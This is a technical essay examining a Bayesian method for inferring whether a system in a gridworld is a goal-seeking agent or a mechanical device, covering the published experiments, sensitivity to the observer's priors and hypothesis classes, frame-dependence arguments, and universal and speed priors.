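| Which of two equally good moves it made (the remainder) | 16.74 |

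The remainder matches about 24 moves from cells with two best actions, which is plausible for a route that crosses some open space. The reconstruction assumes that the other 27 correct moves and all the mistakes came from cells with a single best action, and that the other three balloons, taken as goals, explained the path much less well.

The device mixture does worse because the context table ignores the triangle's position. On a long, winding route, the mixture probably had to treat as irregular many turns that the agent explanation could predict from the balloon's position.

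Orseau and colleagues say that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon "compensates for the suboptimality of the trajectory". The formulas contain no term for difficulty, so difficulty can only help indirectly, because a long, winding route has many points where the agent explanation can predict a move that the devices can't.

Neither explanation predicted the detour very well. On average, the agent mixture gave each move a probability of about 0.34 and the device mixture about 0.28, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Over 66 moves, the agent mixture's small advantage over the device mixture added up to odds of about 98,000 to 1 in favour of the agent. The direct route gave odds of only about 940 to 1, although the triangle pursued its goal more efficiently there.

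The lead is also less secure than such odds suggest. If 20 of the 66 moves were mistakes instead of 15, the agent mixture would need about 9 more nats. That would erase most of the lead unless the device mixture also did worse on the new path.

### One change of goal

In the fifth run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. This is the only run for which Orseau and colleagues report results with the switching prior, which lets an agent change its goal for a small penalty. They also report the result without that prior.

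| Explanation | Cost (nats) | Lead over the device mixture (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that may change its goal | 30.30 | 34.18 |
| Device | 64.49 | 0 |
| Agent with a fixed goal | 92.14 | −27.66 |

The odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device when the goal is fixed, but about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent under the switching prior. The moves and the devices are the same in both comparisons, so the log-odds difference of 61.84 nats comes entirely from the agent explanation.

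A fixed goal fits badly, as it did for the corridor robot that turned round, because part of the path looks like a long run of mistakes whichever balloon the observer assumes is the goal. The switching prior removes this conflict with a penalty of only a few nats in log probability. Each part of the path then looks like competent movement towards a goal, so the observer can also assume a low error rate.

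The observer can predict the triangle's moves accurately before it can identify the goal. Orseau and colleagues plotted the posterior probability of each goal during the run. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle seemed to be heading for one of the balloons other than the magenta one, and this became clearer when it entered a corridor at step 10. The remaining goals called for the same moves, so the observer could predict those moves without distinguishing between the goals. After the triangle turned back, its new goal stayed unclear until it had passed the entrance of the middle corridor, when the green balloon became practically certain.

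The paper is inconsistent about the first target. It first describes the triangle as going towards the magenta balloon, but in its account of the goal probabilities, magenta is ruled out from step 3 and the triangle is later "going away from the blue balloon". The first target was therefore probably blue. The costs are the same either way, because the observer gives all four balloons equal prior weight.

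Orseau and colleagues used the fixed-goal calculation for the other runs because switching made little difference there, but they don't report the figures. An observer who chooses between the fixed-goal and switching versions after seeing the path has some extra freedom. This matters little here, because giving each version half of the agents' prior weight would raise the negative log-probability of this run under the agent hypothesis by only 0.69 nats, compared with a lead of 34 nats.

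They also say that systems that change their goals still count as agents as long as the changes are rare. The experiment includes only one goal change in one run, so it doesn't show how many changes would make the device explanation more probable than the agent explanation.

### One hundred random moves

The device explanation receives a probability of 0.92 in the random run, although plain guessing predicts the moves better than either mixture. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that random behaviour is hard to explain either way, but they don't include guessing in the comparison.

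If plain guessing were added as a third explanation with the same prior as the other two, it would receive nearly all of the posterior probability. The exact share depends on whether guessing is scored on all 100 moves or only the 99 included in the published context counts.

| Explanation | Guessing scored on 100 moves | Guessing scored on 99 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plain guessing | 0.95 | 0.99 |
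| Device mixture | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Agent mixture | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The published posterior of 0.92 for the device explanation comes from a difference of 2.47 nats between two poor predictions. Much of that difference came from one chance streak of four moves to the right. If the device mixture had predicted those four moves only as well as guessing, and all the other scores had stayed the same, the posterior would have been 0.62.

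The device figure covers 99 moves, and the paper doesn't say whether the agent figure covers 99 or 100. If it covers 100, counting the 100th move for the device too would add 1.39 nats to the device figure and lower the posterior to about 0.75.

The agent mixture does at least 5.5 nats worse than guessing. Learning the error rate accounts for about 2 of these nats, and part of the rest presumably arises because the mixture includes no fully random agent.

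"Device" is still a correct label, because a rule that always chooses at random is a device. An observer who expected systems that choose at random could give that rule half of the device prior. The posterior probability of a device would then rise above 0.99, and the explanation behind it would fit the behaviour.

### What six paths can support

The experiments show that the calculation works as intended on clear cases. It classifies paths that look like routes to a balloon as agent behaviour and paths that look like simple reactions as device behaviour. A method that always preferred the more flexible explanation would have failed this check, as would one that called every inefficient route mechanical.

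The check is weak, though, because the experimenters chose both the paths and the hypotheses. Neither a planner nor a context table produced the triangle's moves to the magenta balloon or round the walls, so the expected answer for those runs was based on how the path looks to a person. The exception is the random run, where the source of the moves is known, and neither mixture describes that source well.

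Six runs also can't show how often the method makes mistakes. A stronger test would generate thousands of runs, some from agents with known goals and error rates and some from context tables drawn at random, and count how often the posterior identified the right source. Ostwald and colleagues ran this kind of check on their models of human learning and found the conditions under which identification failed. In the gridworld, it would take very little computing and could show, for instance, how short or erratic an agent's route has to be before the method classifies the agent as a device.

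The experiments also used a much smaller version of the method than the paper's general definition. MacDermott and colleagues describe the 2018 approach as using a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, which covers every computable goal and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. That prior is one of the paper's theoretical proposals, but the triangle in the experiments had only four possible goals, all weighted equally. The results therefore give no evidence of how the method behaves when the observer has to search an enormous space of goals.

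Orseau and colleagues describe their aim as a mostly "non-anthropocentric" definition of agency, one not modelled on human judgement, but they suggest investigating how closely it matches what people think. Existing experiments on goal inference are related but don't test this. Baker and colleagues, for example, told participants that the moving dots were intelligent aliens, so participants didn't have to judge whether the dots were agents.

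*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) used 16 paths through a maze of doors, keys and gems. Some were optimal. In others, the agent corrected a few false steps, turned back for a key it had overlooked, or used up its keys and could no longer reach its gem. At several points along each path, participants selected the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted. A similar experiment could mix such paths with circling and wall-following, and let participants answer that the thing on the screen wanted nothing. The detour would be especially useful, because the method classifies it with more confidence than the direct route, and people might well not.

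### A later test with policies of known origin

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the six runs. The nearest extension is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), in which Xu and Rivera point out that the 2018 method had been tested only in small gridworlds. They keep the idea of a likelihood ratio but apply it to policies whose origin they know.

They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them, they placed rewards at random and calculated an optimal policy, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of being optimal for some reward, the ratio of the two likelihoods is p/(1 − p). The classifier therefore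 estimates a Bayes factor without adding up the likelihoods of all possible goals.

The most informative feature was whether the policy chose actions that leave the system where it is, followed by the number of different states it visited and how soon it settled into a loop. Policies that stayed put less and visited more states received higher scores for goal-directedness. Combining the features improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did barely better than a simple statistical model.

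The source of the behaviour is known in this experiment, unlike in the gridworld runs, but the alternative to a goal-seeking policy is a random one. A wall-following rule is neither random nor optimal for a random reward, so the classifier's success doesn't show that it could correctly classify such a rule as mechanical.

Xu and Rivera also tried a version on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, giving one copy feedback on a single randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text and another copy feedback on every token. They treated the rarer feedback as an analogue of a goal that is rewarded in only a few states. A classifier trained on the models' activations learned to distinguish the two copies. It then correctly ranked three models, trained on a different set of problems, by whether they had received feedback on one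 token, ten tokens or every token.

The classifier evidently detected a lasting trace of how each model had been trained, but it is unclear whether that trace has anything to do with pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a test still needs a way to distinguish a system directed at one goal from one directed at a more finely specified version of that goal. The classifier's labels record how much feedback each model received, so they don't make this distinction.

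## How the verdict depends on the observer's priors and hypothesis classes

The gridworld results assume an observer who gives agents and devices equal priors, considers four goals and expects every device to follow a context table. Another observer could watch the same triangle and reasonably make different assumptions. The ten moves up a corridor are a convenient test of how much this matters because their likelihoods are simple fractions. Under the original assumptions, the moves have a probability of 1/44 under the agent mixture and 1/286 under the device mixture, so the posterior probability of agency is 0.87.

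### The corridor with other assumptions

Each row of the table changes one assumption, except the last, which combines three.

| Change in the observer's assumptions | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Posterior probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/44 | 1/286 | 0.87 |
| The prior probability of agency is 1/10 | 1/44 | 1/286 | 0.42 |
| There are 100 possible goals, and only one favours these moves | 1/1,100 | 1/286 | 0.21 |
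| The device "keep going" has a tenth of the device prior | 1/44 | 1/9.7 | 0.18 |
| Devices tend to be regular (one half added to each count instead of one) | 1/44 | 1/62 | 0.59 |
| Agents err on one move in twenty | 1/6.7 | 1/286 | 0.98 |
| Prior of 1/10, 100 goals and "keep going" together | 1/1,100 | 1/9.7 | 0.001 |

An observer with a prior of 1/10 believes that nine out of ten things moving through such mazes are devices. This belief does not affect how well either explanation predicted the moves, so the Bayes factor is still 6.5, and anyone can combine it with their own prior.

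The observer with 100 goals has little idea what an agent in this maze would want, so puts 99 per cent of the agents' prior weight on goals that predict the moves badly. The number of goals does not matter in itself, because the agent mixture's likelihood would be 1/44 again if 25 of the 100 lay further up the corridor.

The device "keep going" repeats its last action whatever is in front of it. An observer who has watched things slide on ice might give this rule some prior weight. The rule predicts all ten moves with certainty, so giving it a tenth of the device prior is enough to put the device mixture's likelihood above 1/10. The original class of context tables contains the same rule but gives it no weight of its own. A weight of about 2 per cent would be enough to bring the posterior probability of an agent down to one half.

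None of these assumptions is extreme, but three of them together lower the posterior from 0.87 to 0.001. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls this kind of check a sensitivity analysis: if the conclusion varies a lot between slightly different models, the analyst has to reconsider the model. By that standard, ten moves up a corridor are too little evidence for a verdict. The verdict on the published run to the magenta balloon is less sensitive to these assumptions. Its odds of about 940 to 1 would still give a posterior of 0.99 with a prior of 1/10, 0.97 with 100 goals of which only the magenta balloon fits, and 0.81 with both changes.

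### Unequal information

The two mixtures use the same inputs in the formulas but different ones in the experiments. A device reacts to the cell in front of the triangle and to the last action. For the agents, the observer supplies the map of the maze, the triangle's row and column, and the solution to the planning problem for each balloon.

The calculation is still valid, because the map, the starting cell and the past moves determine where the triangle is. A rule that uses the position therefore still maps past inputs and outputs to the next output. But the observer has decided in advance that only agents can use such rules.

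The ready-made plan gives the agents a large advantage. They receive a single penalty of 1.39 nats for not knowing which of four balloons is the goal, because each possible goal determines the best moves in every cell of the maze. A device that needs a separate entry for each cell receives the same penalty every time the triangle enters a new cell. In their theoretical discussion of priors over programs, Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent because the agent "can use the Bellman equation for free" (the equation that gives the value of each action). They suggest lowering the prior for goals, but don't make this correction in their gridworld experiments.

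Part of the goal-seeking explanation's advantage is legitimate, because a short statement of a goal yields many predictions. Assuming that the triangle knows the map is harder to justify. If its sensors reached only one cell ahead, an observer who explained its route as the shortest path to a distant balloon would be assuming it knew something it had no way to learn.

An obvious remedy is to let a device's actions depend on its position too. Suppose that a device has separate probabilities for the four actions in each cell, with the same uniform prior as before. This makes agency more probable in the corridor. The triangle enters ten different cells, and because its actions in earlier cells give no information about a new one, the device mixture assigns each action a probability of 1/4. The mixture's likelihood drops from 1/286 to about one in a million, and the posterior probability of agency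 rises from 0.87 to 0.99996.

Repeating a route does help when the goal leaves the route's details open. For example, the triangle might cross open space in 20 moves, choosing at each move between two equally good ways to approach a balloon. The observer puts the triangle back at the start after every run, and it makes the same 20 choices each time.

| Number of identical runs | Agent mixture (nats) | Devices that know their position (nats) |
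|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 7 | 103.4 | 95.8 |

The agent hypotheses continue to lose 0.69 nats at every choice between two good moves, because they give each move a probability of one half. The device hypotheses gradually learn the path and overtake them on the sixth run, or would on the second if devices never deviated from their tables. A commuter who always takes the same one of several equally short routes to work would also be classified as a device, despite clearly wanting to get to work.

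The observer could also include devices whose tables list the best moves towards each balloon, with the same range of error rates as the agents. These devices behave exactly like the agents. If they have a tenth of the prior probability within the device class, the device mixture's likelihood is always at least a tenth of the agent mixture's. The Bayes factor therefore can't exceed 10, and with equal priors the posterior probability of agency can't exceed 0.91, however long the triangle heads for its balloon. Since no behaviour could distinguish these devices from the agents, the remaining uncertainty is only about which label to use.

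### What more observation can cure

For a triangle that makes T moves up the corridor, the Bayes factor under the original assumptions is (T + 2)(T + 3)/24. This formula shows which disagreements disappear as the corridor gets longer.

| Observer | 10 moves | 30 moves | 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Prior of 1/10 for agency | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 100 possible goals | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
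| "Keep going" has a tenth of the device prior | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A prior of 1/10 for agency lowers the log odds for agency by a fixed 2.20 nats compared with even odds, and considering 100 goals instead of four lowers them by a fixed 3.22 nats. The agent mixture's lead over the context tables, however, keeps growing as observations accumulate, because the mixture has less to learn. An observer who gives meaningful prior weight to the mechanical rule "keep going" moves towards the mechanical explanation instead, because that rule has nothing to learn, while the agent mixture assigns some probability to mistakes that never occur.

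A bend in the corridor will bring this observer into agreement with the others, though more moves in the same direction won't. Suppose that after the ten moves up there is a wall in front, the corridor continues to the right, and the triangle turns right. "Keep going" predicted another move up, into the wall, so its likelihood falls to zero. The turn is one of the best actions for reaching the balloon ahead. Because the hypotheses disagree about this move, it changes the observer's posterior more than ninety moves on which they agree. The posterior rises from 0.18 to 0.96, which is also the new figure under the original assumptions.

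Orseau and colleagues say that an observer's prior bias "quickly vanishes with evidence", but they are describing a prior over all computable devices. A small class offers no such guarantee because it may omit the right hypothesis. Jewson draws the same distinction for statistical models in general, noting that the influence of the prior shrinks as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong model usually remains. When the right hypothesis is missing, the posterior concentrates on whichever available hypothesis is closest to the process that produced the data.

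Even the closest available hypothesis can be far off, as it is for a staircase path that repeats two moves right, then two moves up. Neither a goal-seeking explanation with a balloon far up and to the right as the goal nor a context table with one action of memory can predict the turns, so each has a loss of about 0.69 nats per move for as long as the staircase continues.

| Explanation | Cost after 40 moves (nats) | Cost after 400 moves (nats) |
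|---|---|---|
| Agent mixture | 32.8 | 284.6 |
| Devices that remember one action | 39.2 | 299.8 |
| Devices that remember two actions | 22.6 | 48.3 |

An observer who considers only the agents and the devices that remember one action becomes steadily more confident of agency. The odds in its favour are about 590 to 1 after 40 moves and 3.7 million to 1 after 400. Yet the simple mechanical rule that the observer left out predicts better than the agents, by 10 nats after 40 moves and by 236 nats after 400. Its advantage grows because the loss from a poor fit is proportional to the number of moves, while the penalty for learning a rule's probabilities grows only with the logarithm of that number. More data can therefore greatly increase the omitted rule's advantage without alerting the observer to the rule.

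Statisticians know this kind of misplaced confidence well. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and an observer who thinks it must land heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, yet after 1,000 tosses about 73 per cent of possible records give one of them a posterior above 0.99, and after a million tosses about 99 per cent do. If the choice is between 0.42 and 0.6, the posterior eventually favours 0.42, which is closer to the truth, but after 1,000 tosses 0.6 still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of records. Their analysis covers independent observations, and moves through a maze are not independent, but the staircase example shows that the same problem can arise there. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents such overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics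 and neuroscience.

With very large hypothesis classes, the posterior may not settle on the closest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a classification problem with an infinite-dimensional model in which most of the posterior weight stays on bad hypotheses forever, although the particular bad hypothesis keeps changing.

One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. In the final comparison, a power of one half would reduce the staircase's odds from 3.7 million to about 1,900, so the observer would be less overconfident but would still favour the wrong explanation. Comparing both explanations with plain guessing is more informative here. Guessing would give a log loss of 555 nats over 400 moves, or about 1.4 nats per move, compared with about 0.7 for each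 explanation. Both explanations therefore capture some order but leave a lot unexplained, and finding out whether the rest is noise would require a new hypothesis.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence on the observer is unavoidable, because any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what counts as a system, an action, a goal and adaptation. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue it. They then argue that applying each condition requires a choice.

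An observer can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program is built on a neural network, the agent might include every layer of the network, or only the last few, with the earlier layers as part of its environment. The best policy can change with the boundary. This is a serious difficulty for the Bayesian comparison, which starts from a system that the observer has already picked out. The observer also cannot choose the boundary by checking which one gives better predictions, because moving it changes the outputs to be predicted. For example, a likelihood for the turns of a steering wheel is not comparable with one for the movements of a car.

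**The source of action.** A wall's fall seems to originate in the wrecking ball that hits it, whereas a bird's wingbeat seems to originate in the bird. Abel and colleagues cite work on finding agents in causal models, where the answer depends on which variables the model includes. The 2018 method largely avoids the question of where an action originates. It can treat the blow as an input and the fall as an output, and the device "fall when hit" then predicts the fall well.

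A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues conclude that the observer needs some further principle to tell meaningful goals from empty ones. One such principle is to compare a goal's predictions with those of devices. For the broken thermostat, the device "always output 20" predicts just as well as the goal, so attributing the goal doesn't improve the prediction. The corridor example still supports their wider point, because its result changed with the list of goals and devices.

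A policy that assigns a fixed action to each state looks adaptive because its output changes with its input, but it also looks rigid because it always responds to the same input in the same way. An observer can make the Bayesian comparison without deciding whether such a policy is adaptive. AlphaGo's policy network is rigid in this sense, but an observer can still find that the goal of winning best predicts its moves.

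Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Their claims also differ in strength. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible choices give different answers in some cases. This shows that agency can depend on the frame, but not that reasonable observers will often disagree.

They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that predictive power might guide it. The corridor example can test this on a small scale. Under the original assumptions, the overall mixture of agents and devices gives the ten moves a probability of 1/76. Adding "keep going" to the device class raises this to 1/16, almost five times as high. After the bend, both frames give the eleven moves a probability of about 1/92, so neither has an advantage. Observers with different hypothesis classes can compare their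 frames as long as they are predicting the same outputs. They should either choose the frames before seeing the moves or average over the frames, for the same reason that they should not pick the best of 128 devices after seeing the moves.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their arguments concerns how finely an observer should distinguish goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. It may also just want to stop being hungry.

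Splitting one goal into ten finer ones that predict the same moves leaves the agent mixture unchanged if they divide the original goal's prior weight among them. But an observer who gives every goal on the list the same weight will get a different answer. Suppose the observer splits the goal of reaching the balloon ahead in the corridor into ten, such as reaching it to pop it or reaching it to carry it off. Ten of the 13 goals then favour moving up, and the posterior probability of agency rises from 0.87 to 0.95. If the observer instead splits the goal of reaching one of the balloons behind the triangle, the probability falls to 0.67. The triangle's behaviour is the same in every case, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the way an observer describes goals can affect the measurement.

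They also imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. This was an objection to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives such a mouse a score of zero because nothing it does affects its goal. The 2018 method is more vulnerable to this objection. Suppose the observer of the triangle's random run adds a fifth goal, a balloon outside the maze that the triangle can never reach. All four actions are then equally good, so an agent with this goal should take each with probability 1/4, which describes random behaviour perfectly and fits the run better than the device mixture does. With the five goals weighted equally, the posterior probability of agency for the random run rises from 0.08 to 0.80 if the observer scores the new goal on all 100 moves, or to 0.94 if the observer scores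 it on only the 99 moves that the device mixture's figure covers.

The observer can prevent this by excluding goals that the system can't affect, or by giving random choice a reasonable share of the device prior. Both choices are easy to defend, but Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that the observer must then decide in advance what counts as a real goal.

Their argument from complexity is weaker. When two mice compete for a piece of cheese and one walks away, the other's best response depends on whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This shows that goal-directedness can be very hard to measure and that a simple model may give the wrong answer. It doesn't follow that there is no right answer for a given model, just as the difficulty of forecasting next month's weather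 doesn't mean there is no correct forecast.

Looking inside a system may not free the observer from making assumptions about its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this with up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two tasks. They trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights, and it did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about systems in general because it used simple tasks of sorting data points and only a few kinds of classifier, and they acknowledge that the failure may come from the classifier.

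Their view is milder than their main conclusion suggests, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate. Orseau and colleagues, who call their probability subjective, could agree with most of this.

Others have looked for a definition of agency that doesn't rank explanations. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent with certain beliefs and a certain goal. This test doesn't use device priors, but someone still has to propose the decision problem that the system is supposedly solving. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that interpretations based on the intentional stance can vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and focuses instead on explaining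 how a system initiates its own actions. If Abel and colleagues are right that identifying the source of an action depends on a reference frame, that approach depends on one too.

### What remains objective

Dennett answers the charge of subjectivity by saying that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact. The same reply applies to the Bayesian comparison once the observer has fixed the priors and the hypothesis classes. The figure of 0.87 then follows by arithmetic from these assumptions and the record of behaviour, and that relation can be objective even though the observer chose the assumptions.

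This answers Rajcic and Søgaard only in part, because Dennett wanted more than agreement on the arithmetic. In *True Believers*, he suggested that it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. The posterior probability of agency does depend on what the observer knows. Someone who knows about sliding objects gives the triangle a 0.18 probability of being an agent, while another observer gives it 0.87. Nozick's Martians, who can predict every movement from physics, would give a human being a probability of practically zero.

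The agent mixture's own likelihood is closer to what Dennett had in mind. It is 1/44 for both observers of the triangle, a log loss of 3.78 nats over ten moves, compared with 13.86 for guessing. Learning about sliding doesn't make the agent explanation predict any worse, and neither would learning Martian physics. Dennett held that the presence of one pattern doesn't rule out another, and two explanations can both predict well. But their posterior probabilities must add up to 1, so a good mechanical explanation lowers the probability of agency. An observer who wants to know whether a goal-based pattern is present should therefore look at how far the agent explanation beats guessing, and use the posterior only to decide which explanation predicts better.

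Even the agent mixture's likelihood depends partly on the observer, since it drops to 1/1,100 with 100 possible goals. Dennett accepted some relativity of this kind. He allowed that different cultures might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, and that two rival interpretations might work about equally well. In that case, he said, it is an objective fact that neither is better. Likewise, it is a fact about the corridor that ten moves in a straight line fit both a triangle that wants the balloon and one that merely keeps going.

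## Whether every behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal

An observer who may add any goal to the list can make every behaviour look purposeful. Two constructions are enough.

The first is a goal that gives every outcome a reward of zero. All actions are then equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for the general problem that behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward.

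The second construction rewards the system for doing exactly what it does. For any rule that picks one action in each situation, the construction gives that action a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0, so following the rule is the only optimal behaviour. The robot that went back and forth between cells 5 and 6 of the corridor can then be described as an agent whose goal is to go right in cell 5 and left in cell 6.

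### What a made-to-measure goal costs

A Bayesian observer can allow both kinds of goal without calling everything an agent. An agent with zero reward and an agent whose balloon is out of reach both choose at random, so neither explanation predicts better than guessing. Either one gives the robot's eight moves back and forth a probability of 0.004, compared with 0.25 under the device mixture.

A goal tailored to a fixed rule predicts that rule's behaviour perfectly, but every rule has such a goal. The corridor allows 128 fixed rules, and an observer who includes a tailored goal for one of them has no reason to leave out the other 127. In the table, these 128 goals share part of the agents' prior weight, and the two balloon goals share the rest. Agents with tailored goals make no errors.

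| Share of the agents' prior for "do exactly this" goals | Posterior probability of agency, four moves right | Posterior probability of agency, eight moves back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.0003 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| 1/2 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the agent mixture is a copy of the device mixture, so no behaviour can favour either. With smaller shares, the back-and-forth robot still looks more like a device, but the observer can't become as sure that it is one.

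The result depends on the share, so the observer needs a reason for choosing one. Simplicity is an obvious possible reason, because "reach the balloon in cell 9" is shorter than a list of moves for seven cells. Universal priors extend this idea to everything a computer program can describe.

### A prior over all programs

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable hypothesis. Imagine a computer that reads its program from a series of coin tosses. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs have more weight than long ones. Orseau and colleagues suggest using these weights for devices. Each device d is a program of length ℓ(d) that takes the past inputs and outputs and returns a probability for each possible next output. The mixture is

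M_d(y | x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(d) · d(y | x)

The usual limit on a mixture's excess cost applies here too. If some device d* describes the system correctly, then

M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−ℓ(d*) · d*(y | x)

The mixture's cost therefore exceeds that of d* by at most ℓ(d*) bits, or 0.69 nats per bit, however long the trajectory.

This solves the problem of the omitted rule. On the staircase path of two moves right and two moves up, the log loss after 400 moves was 284.6 nats for the agents seeking a distant balloon and even higher for the observer's context tables. If a 60-bit program can generate the staircase, the universal mixture contains that program, so the mixture's log loss is at most 41.6 nats after any number of moves.

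A program's length depends on the programming language. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a favourite explanation has the one-character program "0" and every other explanation needs an extremely long program. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

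### A ceiling on the evidence for agency

Any program that computes the agent mixture is itself a device, because it turns histories into probabilities for the next output. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an "interpreter" for agents. It contains a planner and works through the list of goals.

Suppose the interpreter has a length of c bits. It then has a weight of 2^−c in the device mixture, and the same inequality gives

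M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−c · M_g(y | x)

No behaviour can provide more than c bits of evidence for agency, so with equal priors the odds in favour of agency can't exceed 2^c to 1, and its posterior probability can't exceed 1/(1 + 2^−c). This limit is 0.89 if c is 3 and 0.999 if c is 10. The gridworld observer who gave imitations of the agents a tenth of the device prior faced the same kind of limit.

In practice the ceiling may be very high. The run in which the triangle changed its goal gave the strongest published evidence for agency, a lead of 34.18 nats, or 49 bits. A program containing the maze, a planner and the averaging formula would hardly fit into 49 bits, which is about six characters of ordinary text. If the program took 4,000 bits, and the agents' lead kept growing as fast as it did on the detour to the blue balloon, the triangle would have to make about 16,000 moves before the lead reached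 the ceiling.

The number c measures how much information about planning the observer has built into the agent class without counting it in the length of an agent's description. An observer whose language already includes a planning command can write a very short interpreter, and will find little difference between calling something an agent and calling it a device.

A similar limit applies in the other direction. Take a deterministic device whose program has ℓ bits. A short addition of k bits turns the program into a utility function that runs it on the history and returns 1 if the system's latest action matches the output and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal does best by copying the device at every step. The goal is ℓ + k bits long, so a universal prior over goals gives it 2^−k times the device's weight.

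The agent also has an unknown error rate, which multiplies its likelihood by 1/(T + 1) after T moves without an error. If all the devices are deterministic, the result is

M_g(y | x) ≥ 2^−k · M_d(y | x) / (T + 1)

The evidence for a device therefore can't exceed k + log₂(T + 1) bits. After 1,000 moves, the second term is only 10 bits. An observer can replace this growing term with a constant by assigning a positive prior probability to an error rate of exactly zero.

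This limit does not apply to some random devices. A gridworld agent gives its four actions at most two different probabilities, one for the best actions and one for the others. Suppose a device moves up with probability 1/2, right with probability 1/4, and left or down with probability 1/8 each. The closest agent's log-likelihood is lower than the device's by about 0.03 nats per move on average, which adds up to 29 nats over 1,000 moves and keeps growing.

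Because of these two limits, Orseau and colleagues' remark that the bias of a universal prior soon vanishes applies only to predictions when the system is deterministic. Both mixtures learn to predict the system well, but once they predict it equally well, further moves give no evidence about which label is better, and the programming language still affects the posterior.

### When no program can imitate the agents

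The ceiling exists only if some program computes the agent mixture. Such a program clearly exists for four balloons in a small maze. Orseau and colleagues also propose a universal version that uses Solomonoff's prior over reward functions. This amounts to inferring the goals of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally while treating every computable environment as possible.

AIXI's beliefs are a mixture like Solomonoff's, and no program can compute such a mixture. If a program could, we could use it to build a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the program assigns the lower probability. The program would mispredict this sequence at every step. But the sequence would be computable, and Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict every computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

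So the device class isn't guaranteed to contain an interpreter for AIXI-like agents, although Orseau and colleagues write as though it contained one for all agents. If it lacks one, evidence for agency might grow without limit, but the observer couldn't calculate the posterior exactly.

The ε-greedy policy may not be computable even when the environment and goal are. The policy treats actions as equally good only if their values are exactly equal, and a program may be able to calculate two values to any number of decimal places without ever establishing that they are equal. In a finite maze with simple rewards, the observer can determine exactly whether two values are equal.

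### Charging for computation

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines one that gives a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps a weight of 2^−ℓ/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. The paper proves that if a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), predictions based on this prior make a number of errors that grows at most logarithmically with that length.

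This prior is computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time. They also prove that no method can approximate it closely in polynomial time. The proof again uses a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one the predictor considers less likely.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for devices because it makes it harder for devices to imitate agents. The prior lowers the interpreter's weight as its planning time grows, so the ceiling rises from c bits to roughly c plus the logarithm of the planning time. The increase is often small, since a hundred billion steps of planning add only 37 bits. It is large when planning requires an exhaustive search. Examining every sequence of 100 moves with four options each would add 200 bits.

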